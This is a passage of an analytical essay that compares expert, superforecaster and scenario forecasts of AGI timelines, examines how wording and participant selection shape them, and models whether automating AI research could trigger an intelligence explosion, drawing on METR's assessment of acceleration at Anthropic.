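Switching from means to medians has little effect on the 50% dates. It mainly lowers the probability of very early and very late dates, because medians give less weight to the minority who expect AI to automate everything soon and the minority who think it may take many centuries. Nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the occupations question.

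Poor curve fitting explains little of the gap. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's three answers, and the curve sometimes missed them badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

Whether 2073 is a better headline figure than 2047 depends on why the two questions got such different answers. If people misunderstood one of them, averaging the two carries that mistake into the combined estimate. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling the questions and very low confidence that medians are an improvement. He also grants that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", since it changes so much with the wording.

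A single date also hides how divided the respondents are. For full automation of labor by 2100, one large group gives a probability near zero and another gives a probability near 100%. The 50% date falls between the two groups, where there are few respondents. Respondents may not realise how far apart they are. Of the 671 who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

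LEAP has the same kind of spread. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For example, the median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 25% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

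### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the main current forecasts, with the 2023 survey and *AI 2027* for comparison. "Stage" shows whether a forecast is about an ability that exists somewhere, a product on sale, or a changed society.

| Who and when | Milestone | Stage | Condition | Statistic | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AGI | Capability | None stated | Most likely year | 2027 |
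| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Capability | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Each author's judgement of what is likely | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) | Capability | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Range of probabilities | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Capability | None | Median | 2030 |
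| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | Capability | None | Median | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | "General AI" that passes several tests | Capability, publicly announced | None | Median | November 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI in non-physical work | On sale at a limited price | Arrives before 2100 | Median | 2050 |
| The same, after conversion | AGI in non-physical work | On sale at a limited price | None | Approximate median | 2057 |
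| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Impact at least equal to agriculture's | Transformation | None | Mean probability | 35% by 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | Capability | No major disruption to science | 50% date of the averaged curves | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | Capability | None | 50% date of the averaged curves | 2116 |

The bottom two rows are poor evidence against an early date. The respondents answered three years ago, and their 50% date is 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on the version of the question.

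The panel and the scenario writers disagree less about AI's impact than their AGI dates suggest. *AI 2027* predicts that the effect of superhuman AI over the following decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. LEAP's experts give a 35% chance of something on that scale by 2040, so they consider it less likely than not but still a serious possibility.

A modest gap also remains on software tasks, where everyone uses METR's measurements and the wording leaves little room for interpretation. The record task length was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubles every four to five and a half months, the pace Kokotajlo has used in his forecasts, it will reach eight hours around the end of the year. LEAP's superforecasters and experts expected this in 2028 and 2030, respectively. That is a gap of one to four years, much smaller than the gap for AGI.

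TED-AI is the best match for LEAP's AGI, since both are about office and other cognitive work. TED-AI has to equal the top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. (A footnote in the institute's summary mentions "top human performance" instead, which would make the two standards almost the same.) LEAP's AGI must also be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it exists, which could add a few years.

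Comparing probabilities by a given date avoids confusing modes with medians. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though that allows 11 more years. LEAP's figure might be higher if it had reported means instead of medians, but the dates would still be far apart. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a forecast that allowed for a slowdown would be later and somewhat closer to LEAP's.

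Wording might explain much of the remaining gap. LEAP's median is 24 years after the panel answered. Asking for a year rather than a probability, or the reverse, changed the wait for HLMI by a factor of two. Halving LEAP's wait would bring its date to 2038. Asking about occupations rather than tasks made a larger difference, nearly a factor of four. LEAP's definition requires AI to outdo professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, while TED-AI's refers only to tasks. Dividing LEAP's wait by four would bring its date to 2032 and remove most of the gap.

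Wording could plausibly explain at most that much, and it probably explains much less. LEAP's definition mentions tasks as well as occupations, and its panelists write out their reasons instead of answering many questions in 15 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure the effect of wording by giving half of its panel the definition of TED-AI and the other half LEAP's.

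## How much depends on who takes part?

If different groups answer the same question differently, wording can't fully explain the disagreement. In several recent studies, economists, AI company staff, superforecasters and the public answered the same questions, which makes it possible to measure how much the choice of participants matters.

### Groups that answered identical questions

The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from the computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists on LEAP's panel in its first three waves in 2025. It compared each pair of groups on every question where one direction clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The panel's answers don't support the common assumptions that economists doubt AI and that industry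 staff believe in it.

Each group in the panel has only 68 to 119 members, so real but moderate differences between groups might not show up. Only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the result is weak evidence about the people who build the most advanced systems.

A separate survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found similar agreement between groups. The survey asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

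| Group | Average chance of slow progress | Middle half of answers | Average chance of rapid progress | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 17–60% | 14% | 7–20% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 38% | 17–60% | 16% | 5–20% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 30–66% | 13% | 5–15% |
| American public | 41% | 20–60% | 18% | 5–25% |

A person's profession is a poor guide to their forecast. The groups' averages for slow progress differ by at most seven percentage points, while the middle half of the economists' answers alone spans 43 points.

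Forecasts can differ more between two samples of the same profession than between two professions. LEAP's panelists answered a shortened version of this survey in February 2026, and the median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original survey. In both surveys, economists and AI professionals differed by less than 10 percentage points. Timing may partly explain the gap between the two groups of economists, because many of the original respondents had answered months earlier, before the latest models came out.

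The groups' forecasts differ more when the question is about a distant and extreme situation. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year around 2050, and the median AI professional forecast 3%. When respondents were asked to assume rapid AI progress, the medians were 3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI professionals.

The public differs from experts more consistently. In LEAP's first three waves, members of the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. For example, they expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while experts expected 18%.

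### Are superforecasters sceptical by temperament?

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', which encouraged the idea that skilled generalists are naturally sceptical. LEAP's early results partly supported this idea. Superforecasters broadly agreed with experts in 69% of forecasts, predicted less progress in 26% and predicted more in 4%. They expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, compared with the experts' 20%. But they expected drugs discovered by AI to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

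By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median dates were slightly earlier than the experts' for both AGI and day-long software tasks. Over the previous nine months, the same superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Heavy reliance on past trends may explain the superforecasters' forecasts better than a sceptical temperament does. Scepticism should push forecasts in the same direction whatever the year or the question, and these forecasts moved too much for that. In the economic survey, superforecasters were the only group whose main reason for their growth forecasts was historical growth. In 2022, the history of AI was largely one of failed predictions, so extrapolating from it gave a late date. By 2026, years of measurements showed that AI could complete longer and longer software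 tasks, and extending that trend gives an early date. The superforecasters also had more to correct. The Forecasting Research Institute found that they had underestimated AI's progress on several tests by more than the experts had.

The reversal is small, though. The two groups' AGI dates are three years apart, while the middle half of the probability in the experts' forecast spans 26 years. Superforecasters have mostly caught up with the experts, but they still expect AI to have slightly less impact by 2040.

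### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at the leading AI companies seem the most likely to hold unusual views, and the large surveys include few of them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

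The 40-to-60-minute interviews were mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last, until the process no longer needs people. Company researchers mostly saw steady improvements to existing systems as a clear path to AI that can do AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, and were more sceptical of explosive growth.

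The split between academics and other researchers was only partial. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible. Sixteen of the 25 researchers interviewed raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and at least seven of those 16 worked outside academia, since only nine of the 25 were academics. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

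The participants suggested several reasons for the split. One company researcher said people inside the companies had watched progress happen and seen the arguments against it fail. Others said their managers encouraged them to discuss these scenarios. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one PhD student said people who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers also said strong believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, which would make opinion in each place more uniform even if nobody changed their mind.

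If company researchers have seen better evidence, other people should move towards their view, but if the companies mostly attract people who already believe in rapid progress, the researchers' agreement with each other adds little evidence. The interviews can't separate these two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

The sample is also too small and too selective to show how common any opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 came through other participants or through contacts at an AI safety training programme, which also funded the study. Most of the others had published on relevant topics or had links to workshops about them. The interviewers looked for dissenters by asking participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. One author sorted the answers into themes, and nobody checked whether a second reader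 would have sorted them the same way.

### Who answers, who is invited and who volunteers

Most of the experts who could have taken part in these studies did not:

| Study | People invited | People who took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | About 20,000 AI researchers | 2,778 | About 15% |
| Field and colleagues | 182 AI researchers | 25 | 14% |
| Karger and colleagues | 4,866 economists and AI professionals | 147 | 3% |
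| The same survey | 1,395 members of the public | 401 | 29% |
| The same survey | 54 superforecasters | 38 | 70% |

The economic survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour for up to ten hours. The economists who completed it were younger and less experienced than those invited, and had fewer publications in top journals. Only 35% were from North America, compared with 55% of everyone on the survey team's full list.

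Karger and colleagues corrected for part of this by giving more weight to economists from underrepresented experience levels and regions, and the results barely changed. Imbalances in experience and region therefore seem to have mattered little, but the weights can't correct for differences in opinion. If economists who find AI exciting were more willing to spend a whole day on the survey than others with the same experience in the same region, the weighted results would still overrepresent their views.

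LEAP is an expert panel whose organisers looked for highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, influential policy specialists and technical staff at leading companies. Of its 68 economists, 54 are professors. A policymaker might well consult people like these, but a reputation usually takes years to build, so the panel may have too few of the younger researchers who work with the newest systems every day.

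Most of the superforecasters in the economic survey qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics, run by an American intelligence research agency. This is good evidence of forecasting skill, but it may not carry over to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Anyone can write a scenario without being invited, but someone who expects AI to change little before 2050 has less reason to spend months writing a story about 2027. Published scenarios therefore probably lean towards early dates, even if every writer is honest. Government planning exercises are an exception, because their organisers deliberately include slow futures.

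This kind of selection may explain much more of the gap than profession does. Replacing LEAP's experts with its superforecasters moves the forecast AGI date by only three years, whereas the scenario writers' dates are more than 20 years earlier than the panel's. But the writers answered different questions, so nobody can tell how much of that larger gap comes from who took part. The writers may also have chosen this work because they recognised the importance of AI early, so selection can explain why they agree without showing that they are wrong.

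### The dispute over non-response

The AI Impacts survey has attracted the most criticism over who replied. In a discussion below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. She noted that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and that even basic traits such as age and employer probably differ between people who reply and people who don't.

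AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that the response rate was no worse than in similar surveys, but not what the 85% who didn't respond think.

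The survey team's other checks are more informative. About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few sceptics can have left when they saw questions about extinction. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as among all respondents. That result therefore can't be due to people with a strong interest in AI risk replying in large numbers.

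That check covers the answers about risk, but the dates could still be biased. The clearest evidence on dates points the opposite way from the critics' concern. People who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier, so including more of them would have made the survey's date earlier. Women were 66% as likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited.

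About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated that for the true figure to be 20%, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the others. He found that implausible, because the largest differences in response rates between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold. A bias of that size would put the true figure at about 30% if worried researchers were more likely to respond, or about 50% if they were less likely to.

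The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the effect on dates. Suppose half of a survey's respondents expect HLMI by 2047, and people with that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply. The true share would then be 40%. In this survey, the share expecting HLMI rises slowly with the date, so a ten-point shift could move the median date by a decade or more. The survey's 2047 date is therefore less reliable than its large sample suggests, although there is no sign of a bias this strong.

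A higher response rate might be hard to achieve. lilly suggested contacting fewer people and offering each $100, but Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. Even if everyone responded, one kind of selection would remain, because people who choose a career in AI probably already think it is promising, as another commenter, Joshua Blake, pointed out.

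### Reasons to lean one way

A forecasting tournament works best when organisers can soon reward people for being right, which they can't do for forecasts about 2050. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for long-term ones. The economic survey paid people for their time and offered $500 prizes to the experts and superforecasters who gave the best explanations, but none of that money depended on whether a forecast came true.

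When forecasters aren't rewarded for accuracy, other motives have more influence. AI companies need investors, and a startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading ones have to "raise another $20 billion every year". The leaders of these companies give early dates. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. LEAP's industry staff were no more optimistic than its other experts, so the leaders may be exaggerating. But few of those staff worked at the leading companies, so the panel may have missed the people who agree with their leaders.

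Campaigners for stricter AI rules also benefit when the danger seems close. Some critics suspected AI Impacts of wanting results that would please its funders. AI Impacts replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, and that it spends much of the money it raises for the survey on paying respondents, to reduce bias. Funders don't always get alarming results. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also supported work on AI risk, paid for the economic survey, in which most groups expected growth close to recent trends.

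Sceptics have motives too. One company researcher said that people in universities avoid talking about AGI because they fear losing funding. A late date is also safer for a forecaster's reputation. If someone predicts AGI for 2027 and it doesn't arrive, the mistake will be clear within months, but a forecast of 2060 can be proved wrong in the next few decades only if AGI arrives much sooner.

People on every side have motives, so pointing them out does little to settle who is right. These motives are a reason to give more weight to near-term forecasts that someone will score, and less to confident statements about the distant future.

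### Arguments moved people less than events did

If groups disagree because they have different information, sharing their arguments should bring them closer. The mixed teams in the 2022 tournament tested this, and after four months neither side had changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

The organisers suggest that people looked for evidence supporting what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. They support this with the finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

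The first of these findings has a more innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to improve slowly at first and then very quickly should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the end of the century. The second is harder to explain away, because people misjudged each other's opinions even in an exercise designed to make them discuss their reasons.

The discussions may also have been too shallow to change minds. One superforecaster complained that the organisers had spread the discussions over 59 questions and that people had little new to say after a couple of weeks. But in a smaller follow-up on AI risk, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and still barely converged. They largely understood each other's arguments by the end, according to Ezra Karger, who helped run both projects and spoke to Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *Ezra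 Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

This is the best evidence that the choice of participants matters, because people with the same questions, rules and access to arguments still disagreed. It mostly concerns the risk of catastrophe, though the two groups also gave different dates for advanced AI. Their starting beliefs probably mattered more than their job titles. Recruiting specialists in threats to humanity may well mean recruiting people who were worried about those threats before they specialized.

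Those beliefs can change. Superforecasters barely changed their views during four months of debate in 2022, but LEAP's superforecasters noticeably raised their estimates of AI's impact over nine months, as new models came out. New results from AI systems may therefore bring the groups closer together even where debate has failed, at least on questions that such results can answer.

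## Will automating AI research speed up AI progress?

New results can help answer how much AI will speed up AI research. In the fast scenarios, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and the improved AI then speeds it up further. *AI 2027* relies on this feedback loop to get from a closely managed coding assistant to superhuman AI research in under two years. Someone who thinks the loop is weak could agree with the scenario about today's AI and still expect the same progress to take decades.

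### The equation behind the loop

Modellers usually describe the loop with an equation that economists use for research in general:

rate of software improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A is the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of the same hardware, and R is research effort. METR's simpler timelines model uses a longer version of the formula that also includes computing power.

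The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given effort produces by 29% if β is 0.5, and by 41% if β is 0.75.

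While people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, so R grows with A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assume that R is then proportional to A. Their paper comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

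On that assumption, each doubling of A also doubles R, and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ at 0.6, the two values of β give opposite results:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of twice the research effort on the growth rate | × 1.52 | × 1.52 |
| Effect of improvements being harder to find | × 0.71 | × 0.59 |
| Combined effect on the growth rate | × 1.07 | × 0.90 |
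| Time for the next doubling | 7% less | 11% more |

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, called r. It is 1.2 in the first column and 0.8 in the second.

These small percentages compound. Chan and colleagues use a recent estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold improvement in the software) take 34 months when β is 0.5 and 75 months when it is 0.75.

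Taken literally, the first case gives infinitely good software in under six years, so the equation must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues accept that r will eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. At 7% per doubling, progress becomes ten times as fast only after 33 doublings, when the software is about ten billion times better. AI might approach its limits before then, so an r slightly above 1 might never produce anything people would call an explosion.

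#### The jump in research effort

An r below 1 doesn't rule out very fast progress either, because replacing people with AI could increase research effort enormously at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

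If research effort rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would become about 63 times as fast. If β were 0.75, progress would then gradually slow, returning to its original pace only after the software had improved about a trillionfold. A forecaster can therefore reject a self-sustaining explosion and still expect decades of progress within a year, unless research needs inputs other than labor.

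### How little anyone knows about β

Nobody can observe β directly. Researchers compare how quickly some kind of software improved with how quickly the effort behind it grew, and calculate r from that. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Type of software | Central value of r | Range |
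|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, gave a range of 1 to 4 but no central value.

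Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results across three areas of AI and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 24% less time than the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Tadepalli's model rules out values above 1. If λ were 0.6 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does also depends on λ.

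Estimates of r from historical data could be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that came partly from hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, which is a poor proxy for the number of staff at secretive companies. And economists have tested this kind of equation mostly on industries that improve by a few percent a year.

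Tadepalli divides A into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An explosion requires fast improvement in both. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do the remaining tasks, the people doing them limit the pace of research. If it can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the company has to spread the same computing power over more work.

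Each part has its own version of r, which must exceed 1. Recent trends give 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. At 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to maintain the pace. In Tadepalli's simulations, both values exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates, not to express a belief, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower value in 80% of cases. Measurements of efficiency also differ the most, by a factor of ten between sources.

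### What could slow the loop down

#### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and millions of AI researchers could think of far more experiments than their company could run. In a simple model that gives labor and experiments equal weight, research effort is the square root of their product. If the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41%, which has the same effect as reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.3. Each doubling of A then takes 15% longer than the last, even if β is 0.5.

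Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a company can run twice as many useful experiments each time its software efficiency doubles, the bottleneck disappears and the original λ applies. This requires small experiments to remain informative. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for both, and the company gets no more experiments per training run than before. In that case, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible.

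It is unclear how reliably small experiments can show what works at full scale. They sometimes miss it, but researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might find better ways to do so. Much of the disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development depends on this fairly technical question, and AI companies hold most of the data needed to answer it.

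#### Work that AI can't do

If people spend a tenth of their research time on tasks AI can't do, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Full automation removes this limit, but the last few tasks may take much longer to automate than the first.

In Tadepalli's model, progress can still explode even though AI never does all the research, as long as the human share falls quickly. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This estimate depends on a set of just 96 tasks and on the assumption that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. But choosing between two research directions might take an expert an hour and still be harder to automate than a month of routine programming.

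That choice is an example of research judgement, which AI appears to be acquiring more slowly than coding skill. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026. In August, it completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. GPT-6 also failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

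The gap may not last long, as the 26% was only 1% in March. In some situations, AI is already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Chan and colleagues also expect AI research to be easier to automate than most other work, because it happens on computers and offers many clear measures of success. That argument is stronger for research that tries to improve a given score than for deciding which scores matter, a skill that the *AI Takeoff* variant of the AI Futures Model treats as a separate bottleneck.

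#### Time and data

Some steps in AI research take time however clever the researcher is, and a large training run can last three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of AI improving AI quickly shrinks towards zero. If each round takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, so this limit is a stronger argument against the most extreme curves than against rapid progress. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, which takes less time than starting again.

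Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. One substitute is to train AI on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. This suits AI research as well as coding and mathematics, because an AI can change some code and measure what happens. It suits biology less, because experiments are slow and their results noisy. This kind of training could therefore produce superhuman AI researchers long before superhuman doctors.

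#### Fast change without the loop

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if computing power stops growing, algorithms improve more slowly and there is no software feedback loop. Their reasoning is similar to that behind the thousandfold jump in research effort, but applied to all of science. The argument doesn't help to date the change, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept it.

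### How much has AI research sped up already?

METR sent a small team to Anthropic in August 2026 to find out whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

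The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

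The data on unreleased models are a good reason to take the acceleration seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these models continue the faster trend, so the acceleration can't have been just a single jump when Anthropic announced Mythos in spring 2026. The data on public models alone could be explained by such a jump, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

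#### How much of it is due to AI?

AI progress can accelerate for reasons other than the automation of AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Around the same time, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspected that Mythos might be the product of an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

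METR had much better data and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combine METR's two figures, a doubling in the speed of progress and an 80% share of that for AI, and conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This fits a calculation on a ratio scale, where AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the remaining 20% contributes a factor of 1.15, for a product of 2. (Taking 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8.) If the 80% is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup implies about 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone. But the 80% is a guess that METR calls substantially uncertain, so the real range is wider.

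Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes that the redacted material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

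The unpublished evidence may be stronger than the published evidence, as Mowshowitz believes, but it isn't conclusive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain.

#### Why twice the progress needs much more than twice the labor

Cotra explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Progress comes from both computing power and better software, so if only software progress speeds up, its pace must more than double. Software progress depends on both labor and experiments. If they matter equally and the number of experiments grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of the software speedup.

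The table applies these two steps to the growth rates in METR's simpler model, 2.6 times a year for computing power and 5 times a year for software:

| Overall progress | Software progress needed | Labor speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4.2 times | 18 times |

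In Cotra's third step, faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labor speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires a labor speed-up of about 10. That is as if everyone at Anthropic had ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers.

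Anthropic's employees estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to METR's estimate. This supports METR's estimate only weakly, because the average answer in April was 4 and employees may be exaggerating. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about 1.6. The table also shows that METR's own range for the labor speed-up, before the third step, is about 2 to 18.

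#### What the acceleration reveals about the loop

METR's estimate is evidence that better AI speeds up research, which is half of the loop. It can't show whether λ is larger than β, because progress should accelerate for a while in either case as AI takes over a growing share of research and total research effort rises from a low level. The two cases diverge only after AI does nearly all the research and that one-time gain runs out.

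Two months before METR's report, Chan and colleagues thought that AI's contribution had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but was probably approaching it. Anthropic sets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November, the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has.

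### What the LEAP panel expected

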